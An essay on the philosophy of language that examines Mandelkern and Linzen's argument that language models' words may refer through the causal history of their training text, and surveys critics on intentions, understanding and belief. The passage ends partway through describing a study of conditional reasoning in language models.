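# What Matthew Mandelkern's reference argument does and does not imply about language models' understanding

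## The argument about reference and the conclusion it supports

A language model (LM) learns from a large body of writing to predict text, and can then generate text of its own. The text it generates usually looks like ordinary English. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether its sentences mean anything or only resemble sentences that do. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called LMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase that became the skeptics' slogan.

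Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher of language, and Tal Linzen, a linguist who studies language models, both work at New York University. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) they ask whether the words an LM produces stand for things in the world, even though the LM learned from text alone. Their guarded answer, that the words may, is still some way from the claim that LMs understand language. One false sentence, which they use as their own main example, helps to show how far:

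> Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that, roughly, no consistent set of axioms a machine could list will yield every truth of arithmetic. Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician best known for a set of axioms for arithmetic.

Reference is the relation between the word "Peano" and the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes it as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to talk about, and the word "speakers" makes it unclear how the description applies to LMs. Speaker reference is a person's own act of picking something out, and Saul Kripke argued in 1977 that it can differ from what the person's words refer to. Someone who points at a portrait of Gödel and says "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is talking about Gödel, while the word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Asserting the sentence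 means putting it forward as true and being answerable for it, so an actor who speaks the line on stage asserts nothing. Understanding the sentence requires at least grasping what would have to be so for it to be true, though philosophers dispute what else it requires.

Mandelkern and Linzen call the thesis that LMs' words refer *referentiality*. They choose not to address directly whether the LM itself refers to anything. They use "word" to mean a concrete string of symbols that may or may not mean anything, so readers can agree that an LM outputs words without granting that it has intentions. Reference matters to them because nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires it. For example, a sentence containing "Peano" cannot be false about Peano unless the name refers to him.

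### The grounding argument

An LM that learned only from text has never tasted or touched an apple, and it cannot sort apples from oranges. Perhaps it has no beliefs or desires about apples either. It is hard to see, then, how its word "apples" could refer to apples. This is the grounding argument, and Mandelkern and Linzen also give a more compressed version of it:

1. An LM receives only form, that is, strings of symbols.
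2. The way symbols are arranged does not determine what they stand for.
3. So an LM's words do not refer.

They expect everyone to accept the premise about arrangement, and their quarrel is with the claim that form is all an LM gets. (Bender and Alexander Koller's better-known argument from form is mainly about whether an LM could *learn* meaning, which is a different matter.)

Apples are a good example for the skeptic. Most English speakers have handled them, so an LM, which has had no contact with them, seems to lack something essential. The contrast between speakers and LMs is much weaker for the name "Peano". Practically nobody alive has met Peano, and most people who use his name learned it from a book or from someone else who did.

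### The reply, step by step

1. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have said nothing. An onlooker can read a meaning into their pattern, as one can read an omen into an eagle's flight, but the onlooker supplies it. Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

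2. Luke knows next to nothing about the man. All he has ever read on the subject is one line: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has had no contact with Peano and could not tell him from Gödel.

3. Luke's one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. If a name referred to whoever matched the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. It is false, so his beliefs do not fix the reference.

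4. A more modest belief does no better. Luke might infer that the man's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting a move of Kripke's, suppose that they did not: both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes, and later generations gave them the names we know. Luke would still refer to Peano.

5. What does fix the reference is the word's natural history, the causal and historical links between a speech community's use of a word and the thing it refers to. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" runs back to Peano. No such line connects the ants' pattern to him.

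6. An LM's training text has histories of this kind too. Suppose an LM learns from the very line Luke read and then produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The string it received came with a history of people using "Peano" for Peano. That history is a fact whether or not the LM has any access to it. Luke has no access to it either, and is in fact wrong about where his word comes from.

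7. The grounding argument therefore misdescribes what an LM receives, and the LM's words may refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen use Luke's case against descriptivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that a name refers by way of some descriptive content the speaker associates with it. They replace it with externalism, a view they take from Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. They use two of Putnam's cases to extend the point beyond names.

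Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". In about 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth may then have shared every belief about what they called "water", yet the Earth word referred to H2O and the Twin Earth word to XYZ. The evidence is that an Earth speaker who said "There is no water on Twin Earth" would have been right, and so would a Twin Earth speaker who said the same of Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the reply that "water" changed its meaning once chemists had worked out the composition, because the chemists made a discovery about water and did not redefine the word. The two words differ in reference because a different liquid figures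 in each word's history.

A second mechanism is deference to experts, which Putnam called the division of linguistic labor. Many English speakers cannot tell elms from beeches and have no belief that distinguishes them. But if such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when they use it. History explains part of this, but ordinary speakers also defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree the experts take it to refer to.

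History carries over to LMs better than deference does. In 1750 there was no expert on H2O and XYZ to defer to, so only history could determine what "water" referred to. Deference looks more like something a speaker does, or is at least ready to do, and it is harder to say whether an LM does it. Mandelkern and Linzen base their case for LMs on history, which comes with the text regardless of what the LM does with it.

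All of this depends on judgments about imagined cases, and not everyone shares them. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon and colleagues reported that people in Hong Kong and people in the United States tended to judge one of Kripke's stories differently. In that story, Gödel stole the incompleteness proof from an unknown man named Schmidt. Jason Stanley replied on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2008) that Kripke himself thought the story might strike people as odd, and immediately followed it with a real case, the name "Peano". Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Yet Machery and Mallon do not argue that mathematicians in Hong Kong use "Peano" to refer to Dedekind. Luke's situation is close to this real case, so the argument about him is better supported than the Twin Earth story might suggest.

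Externalism is close to orthodoxy. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer says in the New Statesman (2025). But that agreement is about human speakers, and it does not settle whether LMs' words refer. Externalists who have considered machines have reached different conclusions, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended referentiality in 2021, but thought the standard externalist accounts were too centered on humans to support it. Patrick Butlin argued that externalism supports referentiality for chatbots but not for LMs. In 2006, David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone concluded that externalism did not support it for the language systems of that time, though in principle it could.

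### What the argument establishes and what it leaves open

Mandelkern and Linzen claim to have shown that the grounding argument fails, and they have if we accept their judgment about Luke. If Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him, any ability to recognize him or any substantive true beliefs about him, then lacking these things cannot by itself stop an LM's words from referring. A skeptic would need to identify a relevant difference between Luke and the LM.

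Mandelkern and Linzen "make no claim to a decisive argument that LMs' words do refer". They call it a tricky question whether an LM's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano through the *right kind* of causal and historical chain, and say they have no decisive considerations either way.

Much depends on what "right kind" means. There is some causal link between Peano and the LM, because people wrote about him, their text went into the training data, and the training shaped the LM. But a program that shuffles the letters of a logic textbook might by luck print "Peano", and although its output would have a causal link to Peano too, few people would say that the shuffled word refers to him. Putnam's principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets it out, makes an appropriate causal connection a *necessary* condition of reference. That is enough to show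 that the ants don't refer, but it doesn't show that the LM does, and it leaves "appropriate" unexplained. Kripke describes an initial baptism, in which somebody gives a thing its name, followed by a chain of speakers who pass the name along. Mandelkern and Linzen treat this picture as a helpful idealization, and it doesn't specify what counts as a link when one of the users is an LM.

Their positive evidence is that LMs such as ChatGPT appear to speak and interact in ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than like the ants. They take this as an initial reason to think that LMs belong to our speech community and, through it, have the right kind of chain. They call the evidence only prima facie, which seems right, because the ants' sentence also looked ordinary. A long, responsive conversation is much harder to produce by accident than one sentence in the sand, so the resemblance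 is some evidence. But it is still evidence about behavior, and the question is how the words come to have their referents.

Mandelkern and Linzen close with another imagined case. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a brainwave-controlled screen that shows text and sends his replies. He gradually learns to use it competently and writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people would say that he has joined our speech community and has referred to Peano. That seems right, and it is good evidence that isolation from the world does not block reference. It is weaker evidence about LMs, because Izzy is a human who presumably wants to get out, and readers may credit him with reference partly for that reason.

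Critics have focused on the difference between Luke and the LM. Some hold that the user of a word must intend, at least implicitly, to use it as the community does. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, goes further and denies that a word's natural history generally grounds its reference.

### The preprint and the published version

Mandelkern and Linzen posted the first version of the paper as a preprint on August 10, 2023. The journal *Computational Linguistics* received it that October and accepted it in April 2024, after revisions. Most of the changes in wording made the paper more cautious.

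The first title, *Do Language Models Refer?*, was about whether the LM itself refers, while the published title is about the LM's words. The underlying question changed less than the titles suggest, since Mandelkern and Linzen had already narrowed it in the old abstract to whether LMs' words refer. But they opened that abstract by asking whether LMs are "saying anything" with their strings, and saying is an act that needs somebody to perform it. They open the later abstract by asking whether the sentences "mean something".

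Smaller changes in the body of the paper go in the same direction. In the March 2024 revision of the preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen wrote that LMs interact "in linguistically ordinary ways" and look "much closer to Luke" than to the ants. In the published text, they call the ways only "apparently" ordinary and drop "much". They also changed a remark about "the claim that LMs can refer" to one about LMs' words. The main point is the same in both versions. Neither offers decisive considerations either way, and both abstracts say that the natural histories of the training strings "may suffice".

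The March 2024 preprint also makes reference depend on whether an LM belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" leads back to the man, whereas the published version focuses primarily on the chain behind the LM's own use of the word. Mandelkern and Linzen still treat membership in a speech community as the main way an LM might come to have such a chain, but they allow that LMs' words could refer even if LMs belong to no such community.

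The claim that Mandelkern and Linzen "showed that language models can refer" is therefore wrong, because the published text does not demonstrate this and its thesis is about the models' words, not the models themselves.

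## What the paper leaves open about the speaker and its intentions

Mandelkern and Linzen try to answer whether LMs' words refer, setting aside whether the LMs themselves do. They also use "word" in a sense that assumes nothing about the intentions of whoever or whatever produces it. This matters because on another usage, which they trace to the philosopher David Kaplan, a string is the word "Peano" partly because of the intention of the person producing it. If LMs have no intentions, then on Kaplan's usage an LM never outputs the word "Peano", and the question of what its word refers to doesn't come up.

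Mandelkern and Linzen return to intentions when they ask what kind of causal chain reference requires. Perhaps a string refers to Peano only if its producer intends it to, and perhaps an LM can't intend that.

### Thick and thin intentions

Their answer depends on what the speaker would have to intend. On the thick version, a speaker's word refers to something if and only if she intends it to refer to whatever fits some cluster of her substantive beliefs. Luke is a counterexample. He wants to speak truly, so he intends "Peano" to pick out whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but his word refers to Peano, not Gödel. An intention of this kind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

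On the thin version, the speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her speech community makes it refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a reflective version, which would require her to think explicitly about reference and speech communities, because many people, including children, refer successfully without ever doing so. They keep an implicit version, in which she somehow represents herself as part of a speech community and intends, without necessarily being able to say so, to use the word in line with its history there. Luke meets this condition, but the ants don't.

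Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether LMs have whatever intentions reference requires. In favor, they mention that people readily say a robotic arm "intends" to pick up a cup, and that LMs plausibly learn to model communicative intentions because doing so helps to predict the next word. Both points are weak evidence. People also say that a car doesn't want to start, and Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), object that modeling intentions is different from forming one's own. Against LMs having intentions, someone might argue that intending requires consciousness, self-representation or goals of one's own, and that LMs lack what is required. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only that nobody hold LMs to a higher standard than children.

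If reference does require a thin intention, then whether an LM's words refer depends on whether the LM has a certain kind of mental state, and Mandelkern and Linzen haven't shown that it has one. This question differs slightly from the question of speaker reference, which they set aside. Someone who points at a portrait of Gödel and calls him "Peano" has a general intention to use the name as others do and a specific intention to talk about the man in the picture. The general intention is the thin one that bears on what the name refers to, while the specific one determines whom the speaker is referring to. An LM might conceivably have the general intention without the specific one.

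The example of Izzy, the man in the sensory deprivation chamber, doesn't show whether reference requires intentions, because Izzy has a human mind and has intentions. To test the intention condition, we would have to keep the screen and the fluent messages, remove Izzy's capacity to intend anything, and then ask whether "Peano" still refers. The altered case is an LM as the skeptic describes it, and many people would be much less sure of the answer.

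### Kiwis and bats

A reviewer of the paper raised a more specific problem. If an LM outputs "Kim won't eat the kiwi", does "kiwi" refer to the fruit or the bird? With a human speaker, the natural answer is that it depends on what she meant. Mandelkern and Linzen give three ways to tell without mentioning intentions:

- Look inside the model. Andy Coenen and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, an early LM, represents an ambiguous word by different vectors (lists of numbers) in different contexts, and that these vectors cluster by sense.
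- Look at the probabilities the LM assigns to other words. If "kiwi" refers to the bird, the names of other birds should be more probable.
- Read the neighboring sentences.

These are all ways of finding out which sense a word has, and a critic can still ask what gives it that sense. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the speaker's intention does. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge her statement false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though everything her listeners could see suggested the other sense.

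I think that judgment is right, but it only shows that an intention overrides the context when there is one.

It does not show that a word has no sense when there is no overriding intention, and they need that claim for language models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument starts from the fact that marks get their meaning from conventions, which differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. So even where a word has only one meaning in each community, something must determine whose conventions apply, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention does. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that LMs may belong to many speech communities at once, because their training text is so varied, but they again hold that context determines which conventions apply. That is plausible when an LM has just written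 a paragraph about tires and windscreens in British spelling. For a sentence with no context, there may be no fact about what "boot" refers to, but Mandelkern and Linzen can admit this without much damage to their argument.

### Whether an LM could have implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the necessary intentions can be implicit. Sita's intention to talk about the animal consists in her concept of flying mammals explaining why she said "bat". They deny that LMs have anything comparable. An LM receives text as tokens, numbered fragments that software selects by frequency, not meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. An LM is trained to predict tokens, so if it has implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, she works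 out which places the names refer to, remembers the F train, and reports this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an LM has no such memories.

Parts of this argument are weaker than they look. A neuron doesn't register whether its signals began in the eye or the ear, but people still see and hear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that an LM encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever the word is used to refer to. That is true of the model's initial vector, but the BERT result shows that it isn't true of the vectors the model then computes from context. If an implicit intention is just an internal representation that explains why a word is produced, then a state that differs between the two kinds of bat is at least a candidate for one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such a state represents patterns in text rather than animals. The dispute would then be less about intention than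 about whether internal states formed from text alone can represent things in the world, which is close to the question the grounding argument began with.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the preprint of Mandelkern and Linzen's paper, which is bolder than the published version. They quote the line "LMs obviously have the right kind of grounding to refer", which is absent from the journal version. Even in the preprint, the next clause makes this conditional on LMs being part of a linguistic community. They also object that Mandelkern and Linzen reduce the thin intention to a general intention to be part of such a community. The preprint does describe it that way, but the published text describes it as an intention to use a word in line with its history, which is closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves require. The remaining disagreement is that Hattiangadi and Schoubye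 say LMs lack such intentions, while Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open.

### Water and oxygen

Ostertag takes the intention condition from Kripke, who wrote that when a name passes from link to link, the receiver must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. On Ostertag's reading, intentions join the links of the chain, and an account that mentions only causes and history omits them. He calls the view that history alone grounds reference "naïve externalism" and concedes that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse it.

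His main argument is about explanation. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he holds that explaining something means showing why it happened *rather than* something else, by citing a difference between the two. For example, only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. Untreated syphilis can still explain why John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, if John had untreated syphilis and they did not.

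The same test works for one question about "water" and fails for another:

1. Why does "water" refer to H2O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth? H2O figures in the history of our word and XYZ does not, so history supplies the difference.
2. Why does "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen? Every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so oxygen figures in that history wherever H2O does. Going back to the moment when somebody first named the stuff doesn't help, because both were there.

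Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could solve this problem. Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists use the word as loosely as anyone else when they ask for a glass of water, so speakers would have to defer only to their scientific usage, and it is hard to see how they could do that without beliefs or intentions. Scientific usage also varies. A chemist who wants warm water to heat a reaction uses the word less strictly than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes.

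An externalist could say that a good answer to "Why does 'water' refer to H2O?" need not also explain why the word doesn't refer to every alternative someone might raise. Ostertag replies that once everyone knows the word is causally connected to oxygen as well, citing causal connections no longer explains anything.

The objection seems correct against the view that history alone fixes reference, but it applies equally to human words. The history of "Peano" leads to Peano's parents and his hat as well as to Peano. Yet Luke's "Peano" refers to the man and his "water" to H2O, so something must determine what each word refers to. If early speakers determined this by being interested in the liquid and not in one of its ingredients, then an LM that joins the chain can benefit just as Luke does. The LM is worse off only if every new user has to contribute an intention. Ostertag has to rely on Kripke's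 condition to show that, and the oxygen example gives it no further support.

He accepts that nothing in principle prevents LMs' outputs from referring if LMs can have referential intentions, or if deference to usage isn't essential to reference. His doubts are about whether either condition holds.

### Reference without intentions

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch assumes for the sake of argument that LMs have no mental states, and argues that the names they produce still refer. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, he is concerned with what words refer to, not with speaker reference. His argument depends on separating two moments that Kripke does not distinguish in his remark.

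Koch argues that once a speaker has a name in her vocabulary, she needs no further intention to keep its reference. People use names more or less automatically, and it is enough that they don't intend to use them differently. An LM without intentions meets this condition trivially. Acquiring the name is harder, because something has to make one's own use continuous with other people's. Humans do this through an intention, but Koch says an LM's design can do it instead, because engineers build LMs to apply words as they are used in the training text. Kripke wanted to exclude cases like the aardvark, and these can't arise with a machine that cannot depart from established usage.

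It isn't clear that LMs are such machines. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks for a poem about him, an LM will use the name for the aardvark. Koch allows that an LM can pick up a name's reference from a user within a single chat. But then there are two chains, one to the emperor and one to the pet, and the design alone doesn't determine which one a given "Napoleon" belongs to. Context usually does, so Koch's argument seems to need something like Mandelkern and Linzen's reply about kiwis.

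Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), agrees with Koch's conclusion but not with his argument for it. He points out that Koch compares having explicit intentions with having none, and overlooks implicit ones. If a speaker who had been talking about Barack Obama said that she had no intention whatsoever of referring to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him, even though she would satisfy Koch's condition for later uses. Green also doubts that LMs use words in "just the same way" as people, since they work with statistical vectors and cannot see the red ball that a speaker describes.

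Green's alternative comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used the term *phatic act* for uttering words as belonging to a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. So long as he is sensitive to its grammar, he has performed a phatic act and "mbwa" refers to dogs. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the written sentence contains no words. LMs are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their ordinary meaning.

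Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim was about what engineers build LMs to do, not how LMs do it, and that on a causal theory nobody needs to perceive the things they name. Both points seem fair. He does not answer the objection about implicit intentions, and writes that Green does not seem to disagree with him there. He objects that phatic acts also need intentions, since a competent speaker whose cough sounds like "go" has not said "go". He adds that grammar is too unspecific to connect a name with its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to have it, he hasn't referred to that person.

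The second of these arguments is better, because Green could answer the first with Koch's own reasoning. If design can replace the intention to preserve a name's reference, it could presumably also replace the intention to speak English.

Samuel Wheeler puts more weight on design than Koch does. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* he argues that training doesn't connect an LM to anyone's naming chain, because the training process treats posts only as data about word sequences, much as a researcher might count the "and"s in philosophy books. He thinks the outputs can still have meaning and truth-value because of the designers' intentions. His bank's automated emails to "Samuel" refer to him or to his son, who has the same name, though nobody at the bank has either of them in mind. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's description of itself as evidence of how LMs work, which is weak support. The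 bank example is better, and it suggests that the intentions behind a word's reference need not belong to whatever produces the word.

The philosopher Jessica Pepp also defends the view that an LM's words can refer without the LM having intentions. In her lecture *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she distinguishes "subjectivist" meaning, which comes from the producer's beliefs and intentions, from "consumerist" meaning, which comes from the language used, whatever the producer has in mind. She holds that human language has both kinds and that LMs' language has only consumerist meaning, so its meaning is different from ours but not an illusion.

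Hattiangadi and Schoubye group Pepp with Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald as defenders of the idea that an LM's text gets its meaning somewhat as a photocopy does. In one reply, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, an LM trained on them would end up with the same internal settings and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. They infer that LMs are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. This may be a problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who rely on sensitivity to intelligibility, but not for externalism, because the words of two identical LMs could refer to different things if their histories differed, as with speakers on Earth and Twin Earth.

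### Which words the argument covers

Even if none of these objections succeeds, the argument may not cover every word. Mandelkern and Linzen's main examples are names and words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "beech". Baggio and Murphy accept a version of the claim limited to such words, but complain that Mandelkern and Linzen don't state this limit in the paper. "Democracy" and "love" also have histories of use, but Baggio and Murphy think those histories lead back to concepts rather than things in the world. "Here" and "now" need a speaker with a location, and it is unclear where an LM is. "Us" and "them" often depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

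Koch's version partly addresses this by covering both names and what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples. These include "gold" and "tiger", and in Koch's view also social terms such as "money" and "point guard". "Democracy" might qualify if it picks out an objective kind. "Here" and "I" do not qualify, and Green notes that Koch's account also omits words like "all", "not" and "must", which don't obviously refer to anything. This limit affects even the standard example, because a chain leading back to Peano doesn't by itself give a meaning to "proved", "arithmetic" or "incomplete". Unless those words have meanings too, the LM has produced a name that refers to Peano but not a false sentence about him.

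Baggio and Murphy also disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen on a more basic point. They follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people refer to things and words do not. If he is right, Mandelkern and Linzen cannot set the speaker aside and ask what the words refer to, because without a speaker nothing refers. Still, it would be odd to deny that an LM's summary of a physics paper has anything to do with electrons, and Baggio and Murphy suggest that the summary is *about* electrons, though neither the LM nor its words refer to them. This preserves some of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, but the connection to electrons now comes from the human language in which "electron" is used, and the LM need not belong to any chain.

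## Why reference does not settle belief or understanding

Mandelkern and Linzen reach their conclusion by showing how little reference requires. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is false, yet his word still refers to Peano. So we can't infer what someone knows about Peano from the fact that they referred to him. Likewise, if an LM's word "Peano" refers, it does so because of the word's history, which would be the same whether or not the model could do arithmetic.

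Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, push this further than Mandelkern and Linzen do. Their simplest example is a program that copies out words picked at random from a body of human writing. When it copies out "Shakespeare", they hold, the word refers to the poet, just as it would in a copy made when a page blew into a faulty photocopier. Nearly all the program's strings are gibberish, and they think that even a sensible one would be a fluke with no meaning as a whole. A stricter view of which causal chains preserve reference might exclude this program. But anyone who accepts the example accepts that a word can refer even when the thing producing it understands nothing.

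Mandelkern and Linzen do not conclude that LMs have beliefs or understanding, and an argument like theirs could not establish either. They grant that one could make a strong case that LMs lack substantive experiences of the things their words refer to, lack the relevant capacities, and perhaps lack beliefs about them. They add that LMs may be totally incompetent about the facts of a subject and still refer, as Luke does. They leave open two conditions on reference that would complicate this slightly. If reference requires a thin intention, an LM whose words refer has at least one mental state. If it requires drawing some of the inferences that other speakers draw, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", the LM also has a little competence. But a person could meet both conditions and still know almost nothing about elms.

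### Learning meaning and producing words that refer

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper is the usual source for the opposing view. In a footnote, Mandelkern and Linzen point out two differences between its argument and the grounding argument. First, Bender and Koller are concerned with something broader than reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) reports that they define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Second, they ask whether a system could *learn* that relation from form alone, and do not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language.

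In Bender and Koller's best-known example, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell in *Agentic Large Language Models*, two castaways on different islands send each other messages along a cable on the seabed. A clever octopus listens in, learns the regularities in what they write, and begins to pose as one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus can't help, because it has never had access to anything the words are about. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen's argument applies here, and the octopus's word "bear" refers to bears because the islanders' word did, the octopus still can't help. Bender and Koller may be wrong about what an octopus could learn, but the history of the word "bear" doesn't show that they are.

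In their textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues list Mandelkern and Linzen's argument among the replies to skeptics about whether LMs understand language. The argument answers one skeptical premise, that a word refers only if its user has had their own contact with the world. A skeptic can give up that premise and still deny that LMs understand. Rhee, for example, accepts that LMs may inherit a derivative sort of reference from human language but denies that this establishes human understanding. It would be equally wrong to argue that because an LM doesn't understand "bear", its word doesn't refer, since Luke's use of "Peano" refers despite his ignorance of Peano.

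Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and therefore about what would count as evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues find in *Machine understanding* (2026) that most views fall into two families, which hold that a system understands something either because of what is inside it, such as an accurate internal model, or because of what it can do. They treat causal history as a requirement that can be added to either, and know of nobody who has developed it into a general account. Their example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient named Alex, but would be in the same internal state if its sessions had been with a different, very similar Alex. History might explain why it understands this Alex and not the other one. But if it had learned nothing useful from the sessions, its history with Alex would not make up for that.

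### New names

Lederman and Mahowald mainly ask whether LMs have beliefs, desires and intentions. They develop a view called bibliotechnism, which holds that an LM is a technology for passing on culture, like a library or a printing press. On this view, an LM has no beliefs or intentions, and any meaning in its output comes from its training text. They argue that bibliotechnism can explain how new sentences have meaning, but that new names are harder to explain.

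Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to pick a historical person and state true facts about that person under a made-up name, without revealing who it was. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald say that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Yet nobody in the training text had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name cannot have inherited its reference as "Peano" might. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for somebody, so the theory could explain the reference if the model had such an intention.

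Perhaps somebody else's intentions give a model's text its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's answers during training, but they expect that models without this training could manage the task too. They also consider the designers, but one team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences while another builds the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning. The user's intentions can't explain the meaning when a random process generates the prompt. They find the reader's intentions the most promising option, though they have doubts about it as well. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be using an English word.

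The alternative is to grant that the LM has intentions. Interpretationism, a view that Lederman and Mahowald take from Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and those predictions are easy to derive. "She wanted coffee" is a good explanation because it also predicts that she will want less after several cups, whereas "the apple wanted to fall" is a poor one because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Suppose someone tells an LM that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The LM may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the LM's training and internal settings explain these answers,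 but they are far easier to predict if we suppose that the LM believes Lu is a professor of French history. An interpretationist can say that the LM does believe this, and can attribute the intention behind "Marion Starlight" to it on the same grounds.

These attitudes do not require consciousness or great intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald point out that, on many views, spiders and fish have beliefs.

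The Robespierre example is unclear because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the LM had settled on Robespierre before it began writing, the name may well refer to him, but the text alone doesn't show that it had settled on anybody. A reader who works out that it must be Robespierre could be supplying the reference, as the onlooker at the picnic supplied a meaning for the ants. One could also accept the example without granting that the LM has beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe Pepp's suggestion that an LM might have a more primitive capacity to "have in mind" a particular object. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying that the new names mean anything.

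Other philosophers require more than a convenient explanation before attributing beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LMs have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether LMs have beliefs and desires. They think this also depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Beliefs are also difficult to find inside a model. Researchers have trained probes, small separate programs that analyze a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that some of these probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on.

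### Inference

Lederman and Mahowald accept that if an LM contradicted itself on every subject, interpretationists would have to deny that it had any beliefs. One can test whether an LM is consistent and whether it can see what follows from what. Mandelkern and Linzen say that an LM should in principle be able to learn inferences, because connections between words are its "stock in trade".

Mandelkern has also tested this directly. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) asked 29 models about inferences that depend on "if", "might" and "must". One valid pattern starts from the premises that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue was too, and that Sue wasn't, and concludes that Mary wasn't. A fallacious one starts from the premise that an envelope must have been upstairs or under a bed, and concludes that either it must have been upstairs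 or it must have been under a bed. For each pattern, they wrote 20 questions in ordinary words and 20 with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". They also reversed the order of the premises. In one condition, they asked a model each question up to 20 times. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would score 50 percent.

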